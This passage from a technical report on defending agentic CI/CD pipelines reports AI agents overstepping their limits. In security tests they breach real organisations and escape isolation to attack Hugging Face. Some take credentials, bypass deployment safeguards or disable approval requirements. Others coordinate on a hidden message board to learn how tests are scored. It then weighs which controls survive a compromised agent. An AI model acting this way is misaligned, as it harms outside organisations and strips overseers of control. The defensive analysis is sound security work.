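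AISI says the test's main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. It also says the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, although OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it.

### Breaches during evaluations

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had connected them to the internet.

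The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also reports that a malicious package from Mythos 5, published on the Python registry PyPI, ran on 15 systems. Of these cases, this is the closest to a harmful software release, because the code reached other people's machines through a public registry, as Cline's unauthorised version did.

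Anthropic later ran a much larger search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found four incidents in all, and no others as serious. All four came from evaluations by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have. Such incidents therefore seem rare even among security tests, assuming Claude recognised the serious ones.

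The July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, involved far more agents. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they escaped its isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to contact one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

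Krentsel and colleagues write that the agents were after the test's reference solutions, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, they were trying to do well on the test. The message board is perhaps the more important finding for pipelines, because an agent's trust boundary has no effect on a channel that the agents have made for themselves.

### What carries over to ordinary software work

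None of these cases took place in an ordinary delivery pipeline, and in each of them the usual protections were missing.

| Case | Safeguards that were off or failed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 122 runs | Cyber classifiers off; internet access deliberately on | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs; the maintainer refused the code |
| AISI's simulation with Astra | Cyber classifiers off | Complete simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs |
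| Anthropic's July disclosure | Cyber safeguards off; isolation misconfigured | Access to three organisations; a package that ran on 15 systems |
| Hugging Face | Built-in safeguards reduced; isolation failed | Agents compromised production systems |

We can therefore infer almost nothing from these rates about how often a coder would overstep while adding an export button. The agents in these tests had been assigned to attack something, and their mistake was attacking the wrong target. A coder isn't assigned to attack anything, and the released version of its model would normally have its filters on.

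The cases show that an agent can take harmful steps without an attacker's instruction, and that it may continue after recognising the harm. A team can't assume that an agent will stay within its task just because nobody has tampered with it. The team also can't assume that its isolation works as intended, since setup errors contributed to several of these incidents and still occur. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its newest test with the internet off, but a misconfiguration still gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended.

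The evidence closest to everyday coding comes from a simulation that OpenAI built from its own internal Codex tasks, reported in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 tasks, the simulation recorded 34 serious flags for Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent changed a deployment script to get around a production safeguard. Another extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and a third turned off the approval required for each action before scheduling an automated job.

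OpenAI's simulation supports its claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than Sol. Both results may be right because the tasks were so different, so a team can't rely on a model's good record in one kind of work when giving it another.

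One serious flag per 1,600 tasks is a low rate, but a busy pipeline running 10,000 tasks would still produce about six. In the export pipeline, a flag would be most worrying if it came from the integration agent. If a required check kept failing and the agent could edit the release script, it might remove the check to finish its job, and the feature would ship without being checked.

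## Which controls still work when an agent is compromised?

Controls can still work when an agent is compromised if a separate program or a person enforces them. These controls can protect credentials, later stages and the release process well, but most of them do little about harmful code that the coding agent had permission to write.

One test separates the controls that can work from those that can't: would the control still hold if the attacker wrote everything the agent produces? Let O be the set of all possible outputs of the agent, and H the set of results that the control should prevent. The control passes if

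Result(o) ∉ H for every o ∈ O.

Instructions to behave well, such as safety rules in a role description or a request that an agent check its own work, don't reliably constrain a compromised agent, because they only make some outputs less likely. By contrast, a compromised coding agent still can't change the main branch if its token doesn't allow writing to it.

A control may stop one kind of harm but not another. For example, restricting the coder's network access can keep source code from leaving its workspace, but does not affect what the finished application sends.

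### Keeping secrets away from agents that read outside text

In the export pipeline, the planner reads the requester's issue. A team can run the planner as a job with read access to the issue and the source code, but no keys, no shell and no permission to change the repository. When the planner finishes, the harness checks that its output is a list of tasks and starts the coder with separate permissions. Even if the requester's text controls everything the planner writes, the planner has no keys to reveal.

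OWASP gives similar advice for agents in CI/CD systems. It says review agents should not hold deployment keys and should run where they can't reach production secrets. OWASP also advises teams to filter pull request text before an agent reads it, which may prevent a compromise but doesn't help after one has happened.

The separation can't be complete, because a planted requirement can still pass into the tasks. The coder also reads outside text, such as the documentation of the packages it installs. A team can withhold secrets from the coder and limit its writing to one branch, but the coder needs some write access to write code.

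GitHub has made it harder to commit a common mistake, which is running code from an outsider's copy of a repository in an automated job that holds the project's credentials. According to GitHub's summary of its recent changes, its standard step for fetching code has blocked this since June 2026 under the triggers that attackers most often exploit, unless the team opts out.

Some teams may not have this protection. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* explains that only projects following a supported major version received it automatically. A project that pinned the step to an exact commit, as OWASP advises for third-party components, has to update it by hand. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), however, states that the change also reaches projects that pinned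 an earlier release.

GitHub also lets administrators specify who may start an automated job and which events may trigger it. Before GitHub introduced these rules, a job ran from the workflow file in the commit that triggered it, so anyone with access to the repository could alter the file and run their own version (GitHub, 2026). GitHub now checks the rules before the job starts. Accounts with write access can trigger jobs by default, but a team can use the rules to prevent a compromised coder's account from starting a release.

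### Separate machines, caches and credentials

Stage separation means that nothing an earlier stage controls can change how a later stage works. For each stage, the team starts a fresh runner (the machine that runs an automated job), fetches the code from a recorded commit and supplies only the credentials the stage needs. The team passes along any file the next stage needs, together with the file's fingerprint, and then discards the runner.

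The reviewer's instructions should come from the main branch, where the coder can't change them, and the release job should not use a cache that less trusted jobs can write to. In June, GitHub gave jobs that outsiders can trigger read-only access to the main branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). That change would probably have blocked the suspected route from Cline's issue-sorting agent to the project's release credentials.

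The change gives less protection against a compromised coder. Once the team merges the coder's code, trusted jobs run it on the main branch, and those jobs may be able to write to the cache. GitHub has since added a setting that limits cache access for each job, so a team can make the cache read-only wherever the coder's code runs. Building releases without a cache is simpler, but each build takes longer.

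Separation can also apply within a build. In the XZ Utils attack, attackers hid a backdoor in the test files of a widely used compression library and altered the build instructions to add it to the finished program. A build does not normally need to read test files. Gazzillo cites an experiment in which restricting the build's permissions stopped this attack even though the malicious instructions were still in place.

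That is a good example of a control that passes the test, since the experiment assumed the attacker had already changed the build. But the experiment covered one known attack, and a team would have to work out what each of its own builds legitimately needs to read.

Reviewing changes to the build configuration can miss malicious changes to the scripts it calls. Gazzillo describes an attack in which the intruder modified one such script, used for deployment, and left the configuration unchanged. OWASP therefore advises extra scrutiny for every file that runs automatically during building, testing or deployment.

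### Short-lived publishing credentials

GitHub says that removing long-lived credentials from CI/CD systems is the most useful single step against supply-chain attacks. The usual replacement is trusted publishing, in which the team registers a particular release job with the package registry. When the job runs, the build system gives it a signed statement of the job's identity. The registry compares the statement with the registration and, if they match, accepts the release without a stored token.

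Trusted publishing leaves no publishing token for a compromised coder to steal. But if the coder can alter the registered job or run its own code inside it, it can still publish under the job's identity, so trusted publishing also needs stage separation.

With staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, the release job uploads a new version, but npm doesn't offer it to users until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. An attacker who controls the whole automated process still can't complete that approval. Both protections are optional, and InfoQ notes that projects have adopted them unevenly.

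Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating a project's libraries, also now waits until a version is three days old before proposing it, unless it is a security fix. The unauthorised Cline release stayed live for about eight hours, so a three-day delay would have been long enough to avoid it. An attack that stays hidden for more than three days would still get through.

A coder that installs packages itself needs a similar limit. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a service that checks packages before they reach a build or a coding agent. Developers turn the service on by pointing npm at it. A compromised coder that can change this setting could point npm back at the ordinary registry, so the team would also have to block network access to that registry.

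### Plugin4Shell and pinned versions

Pinning means choosing one exact version of a component, so that its owner can't replace that version after the team has reviewed it. Marketplaces for coding agents' plugins do this by recording the identifier of the commit they reviewed, and different code should have a different identifier.

In September 2026, researchers at Air Security showed that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not ensure that the plugin code they installed matched the approved version. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a plugin's owner could cause a request for the approved version to return different code. The agents then reported that they had installed the approved version. The attack required no user action.

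The boundary failed because the agents requested the right version but never checked what they had received. If p is the identifier in the pin, x is the commit that arrives and id(x) is its identifier, the agent should install the plugin only if

id(x) = p.

The missing check takes one line of code. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their products, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

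Red Hat (2026) describes a different weakness in Claude Code plugins, saying that they update without pinned versions or any check of their contents. Constantin describes marketplaces that did pin versions, so the two accounts may concern different ways of installing plugins. In both, the user can receive code that nobody reviewed. Red Hat adds that plugins run outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions, so a substituted plugin is especially dangerous.

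Even a correct check shows only that the code is the version somebody chose. If the reviewer missed something harmful in that version, the pinned code still contains it.

### Restricted network access

Four of the attacks that Gazzillo examines started in different ways, but each ended with altered code in the build system sending credentials to a server the attacker controlled. A rule that allowed connections only to approved addresses would have blocked that last step in all four.

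GitHub's own runners ordinarily allow connections to any address. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so that even an attacker with full control of the machine could not change it. As of July, the firewall was in technical preview and could only log traffic, so it could help a team detect a theft but not stop it. Teams that need to block traffic sooner can connect the runners to a private Azure network with its own outbound rules (GitHub, 2024).

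A compromised agent that can reach only approved addresses can still send stolen data through one of them, as the Comment and Control attack on GitHub agents showed. The restriction works best for a coding agent that needs only a package registry and the repository, and worst for an agent that has to post public replies.

A team can apply the same rule to the released application. If the company's servers may contact only approved addresses, the export feature can't send a copy of users' records to the requester's server, even if every agent has approved the code. This is one of the few controls that act on the harmful code itself. It fails if the code sends the copy through a service the application already uses.

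### Tests and scans that the coder cannot edit

A coder that can edit its own tests can make them pass. To prevent this, the team stores the required tests where the coder can't edit them and runs them on a separate runner against the exact commit the coder submitted. The harness merges the change only if the tests pass. Changing a required test needs approval from that test's designated owner.

Test runners also need isolation from the coder's program, which could otherwise interfere with the test results. OWASP recommends automated rules that flag deleted tests and tests with fewer or weaker checks. It also suggests having people write the tests for security-critical matters, such as who may see which data.

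The same distinction applies to security scans. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes how GitHub's coding agent scans its own changes, tries to fix any problems and reports the result in its pull request. If an attacker controls the agent, that report can't be trusted. GitHub can also scan the pull request separately, and a compromised agent cannot control whether that scan runs.

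A security scan finds only the kinds of flaws it was designed to find. CodeQL, GitHub's main scanner, looks for known patterns of vulnerable code, such as user input inserted into a database command. A well-written function that sends a file to the wrong address may contain no such pattern.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records how far the team trusts the origin of a piece of text or code, so that the harness can apply stricter rules to anything from outside. Suppose the label is 0 for material from outsiders and 1 for material from the team. When an agent produces something, the harness gives it the lowest label among everything the agent has read:

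L(output) = min(L(input₁), L(input₂), …, L(inputₙ)).

The issue has label 0, and so do the planner's tasks, the coder's pull request and the merged code. Rewording the planted passage doesn't change the label, because the label's calculation doesn't depend on what the text says. The harness could block any change with label 0 from being merged until a person has read it, and only that person could raise the label.

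The method still works when an agent is compromised, but only if the harness, rather than the agents, assigns the labels and records everything that each agent reads, including any files the agents exchange.

GitHub's read-only cache already applies a crude version of this idea by limiting a job according to who could have triggered it. But that limit doesn't depend on where the text came from. If a trusted developer assigns a stranger's issue, the assignment is a trusted event even though the issue contains the stranger's words.

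The main drawback is that most changes could end up with label 0, because a coder that reads one outside web page passes the label on to all its later work. In a project that takes most of its requests from the public, most changes may have to go through the stricter path. The labels would help more in a company where staff write most requests and agents only occasionally need outside material.

### Signed build records

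A signed build record, also called an attestation, describes how a package was built. In the SLSA specification, the build system records the source and build process it used, along with the package's fingerprint, and signs the record. At the specification's stricter level, the build's own steps can't reach the signing key. Anyone installing the package can check the signature, compare the fingerprint and confirm that the source was the expected repository.

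in-toto, a framework for recording several steps in a software supply chain, covers more of the route. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs the fingerprints of the files they received and produced. If f(inₖ₊₁) is the fingerprint of a file entering one step and f(outₖ) is its fingerprint when it left the step before, the verifier checks that

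f(inₖ₊₁) = f(outₖ).

A mismatch means that somebody changed the file between the steps. Missing signatures can also reveal that someone skipped a step.

These records would help against a release like Cline's, which bypassed the official release process, but only if someone checks them. An installer that required a valid record from Cline's build system would have rejected the package.

The records do not show that the source is harmless. If a compromised coder adds the outside address and the other agents approve it, the records will accurately show that the official build system built the approved commit. A signature from the coder would not help either, because a compromised coder can sign its own harmful code.

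An attacker who controls the build system may be able to obtain a valid signature for a harmful package. InfoQ quotes commenters in a debate about npm, some of whom wanted authors to sign their packages. One replied that compromised build infrastructure would sign the attacker's package too. A key that a maintainer keeps outside the pipeline avoids that problem, although the maintainer still has to know what they are signing.

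### Human approval

A compromised agent cannot force a person to approve its work, but it can mislead them. Human approval is strongest when the agent cannot record an approval, the person reads the changed code instead of the agent's description, and the approval applies to one exact commit. If the approval is not tied to a commit, Hossen points out, a job that fetches a branch by name after the approval runs whatever the branch contains by then.

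OWASP recommends that a developer look at every file in an AI-generated change, understand the code, and approve it before the merge. It does not accept an AI reviewer's approval as a substitute. In the export pipeline, the developer should see the code after the integration agent has resolved any conflicts.

Approval at release takes less work because one decision can cover many changes, but it is harder to do well. A maintainer approving a staged package may know that the release is expected without having read its code. Approval would stop someone with stolen credentials from publishing an unexpected release, but it probably wouldn't stop the release of a harmful export function that has been in the main branch for a week.

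### Which controls limit which agent

The table assumes that the attacker controls one agent completely and that the controls themselves work as intended.

| Control | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Integration agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No secrets; minimal write access | Can't leak keys or edit code, but can assign harmful tasks | Can change only its own branch | Can't leak keys or edit code, but can approve harmful code | Still needs write access to the main branch |
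| Separate runners and caches | Can't alter later stages' files | Can't alter the reviewer's instructions or the release cache | Can't alter the release environment | Can't reach the release job's credentials |
| Trusted and staged publishing | Can't publish | Can't publish | Can't publish | May start a release, but a person must approve it |
| Network limits | Can't contact unapproved addresses | Same | Same | Same |
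| Protected tests and scans | Can't redefine what they check | Can't delete or weaken them | Can't skip them by approving early | Can't skip them if they run again on the merged code |
| Provenance labels | Can't hide that a task came from outside | Can't remove the label from its code | Can't approve a labelled change alone | Can't merge a labelled change without a person |
| Signed build records | No effect | No effect on harmful source code | No effect | Expose a package built from the wrong source |
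| Human approval of the merged code | May catch the result of a harmful task | May catch harmful code | Provides a second judgement | May catch code added during the merge |

The integration agent keeps the most power under these controls. A team can reduce that power by leaving ordinary merges to a merge queue and using an agent only to propose fixes for merge conflicts. The agent's proposal would go back through the tests and the reviewer like any other change.

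### The export feature with a compromised coder

Suppose an attacker controls everything the coder outputs, and the team uses all the controls in the table. The coder's token is limited to the export branch, and the coder can connect only to the repository and a filtered package registry.

| What the coder attempts | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Push to the main branch or start a release | Stopped | Its token and the execution rules don't allow it |
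| Steal the publishing credential | Stopped | Its workspace doesn't contain one |
| Change the reviewer's instructions or the release libraries | Stopped | Later stages use fresh runners and separate caches |
| Send source code to an unknown server | Stopped, or only detected if the firewall just logs traffic | The address isn't on the approved list |
| Delete the test of who can see which records | Detected | The protected copy still runs, and the deletion needs its owner's approval |
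| Edit the release script in the same pull request | Detected | The script's owner has to approve the change |
| Send a copy of each export to an outside address | Gets through unless someone notices it in the code | The coder has permission to write the export function |
| Leave out the access check | Gets through unless a protected test covers it | The code breaks no rule that the pipeline enforces |

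Even a detected attempt to edit the script succeeds if the script's owner routinely approves whatever the coder proposes.

Production network limits could still block the outside copy after release. They would not protect against the missing access check, because the attacker could download other people's records through the export button like an ordinary user.

The best protection against that is a test in which one user requests another user's records and the application must refuse. The person who writes it should work from the company's rule about access, not from the planner's task, which may contain the attacker's version of the rule. The test takes little time to run, but somebody has to think of it before the attack. A compromised coder could also choose a flaw that the team's tests don't cover.

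### GitHub's roadmap and what has shipped

GitHub's March 2026 roadmap for Actions set target dates for several of these controls.

| Measure | Target, counted from March | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what may start a job | Preview in 3–6 months; general release in 6 | Preview in June; general release by late September |
| Network firewall | Preview in 6–9 months | Technical preview by July, with logging only |
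| Locked versions of a job's components | Preview in 3–6 months; general release in 6 | Not among the changes GitHub listed up to July |
| Secrets limited to particular jobs or branches | Preview in 3–6 months; general release in 6 | Not among the changes GitHub listed up to July |
| A live record of what each job does | Preview in 3–6 months; general release in 6–9 | Not among the changes GitHub listed up to July |

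The three unlisted measures may have become available since July. The measure for locked components is especially relevant after Plugin4Shell because its design includes a check that the coding agents lacked, which prevents a job from starting if the fetched code doesn't match the recorded fingerprint.

Limiting secrets would also help against a compromised coder. GitHub plans to give a secret only to the job and branch it belongs to, so an altered job would not receive it. The company also plans to separate permission to write code from permission to manage secrets. Until then, a coder's write access to a repository may include control over its secrets.

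### Evidence and costs

Few of these controls have been tested against a fully compromised agent. OWASP's guidance consists of recommendations, and GitHub's account of its changes doesn't say how many attacks they prevented.

| Control | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens from a broker | Blocked the four attacks in its designers' own simulation | About 2.6 microseconds per decision, and the work of defining permissions |
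| Restricted build permissions | Stopped the XZ Utils attack in an experiment | Working out what each build needs |
| A reviewing agent for security | Worked on short exercises, but often failed against inputs written to mislead it | One extra model call per exercise |
| Read-only caches and execution rules | In use, without published results | Slower builds and some administration |
| Waiting for new package versions | In use; long enough to avoid the Cline release | Three days for ordinary updates |
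| Staged publishing | In use, without published results | One human approval per release |
| Provenance labels | A proposal for pipelines like this one | Human review of every change with an outside origin |
| Human approval of every merge | Recommended by OWASP | Human time for every change |

Controls that ordinary programs enforce need no model calls, and most add little delay after setup. Reviewing agents require more calls, especially under attack. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, the team with a general reviewer needed about seven calls per problem when it was attacked.

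Human time is the scarcest resource. In a survey of 200 security and technology leaders that Help Net Security cites, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software-security challenge. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month. If a careful review took ten minutes, which is an assumption and probably a low one for large changes, reviewing all of them would take

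7,000 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,170 hours a month,

or the full working time of about seven people. If provenance labels and rules about sensitive files sent only a tenth of the changes to a person, the work would fall to about 117 hours. The other 6,300 changes would then depend on automated controls, and a compromised coder would try to make its change look like one of them.
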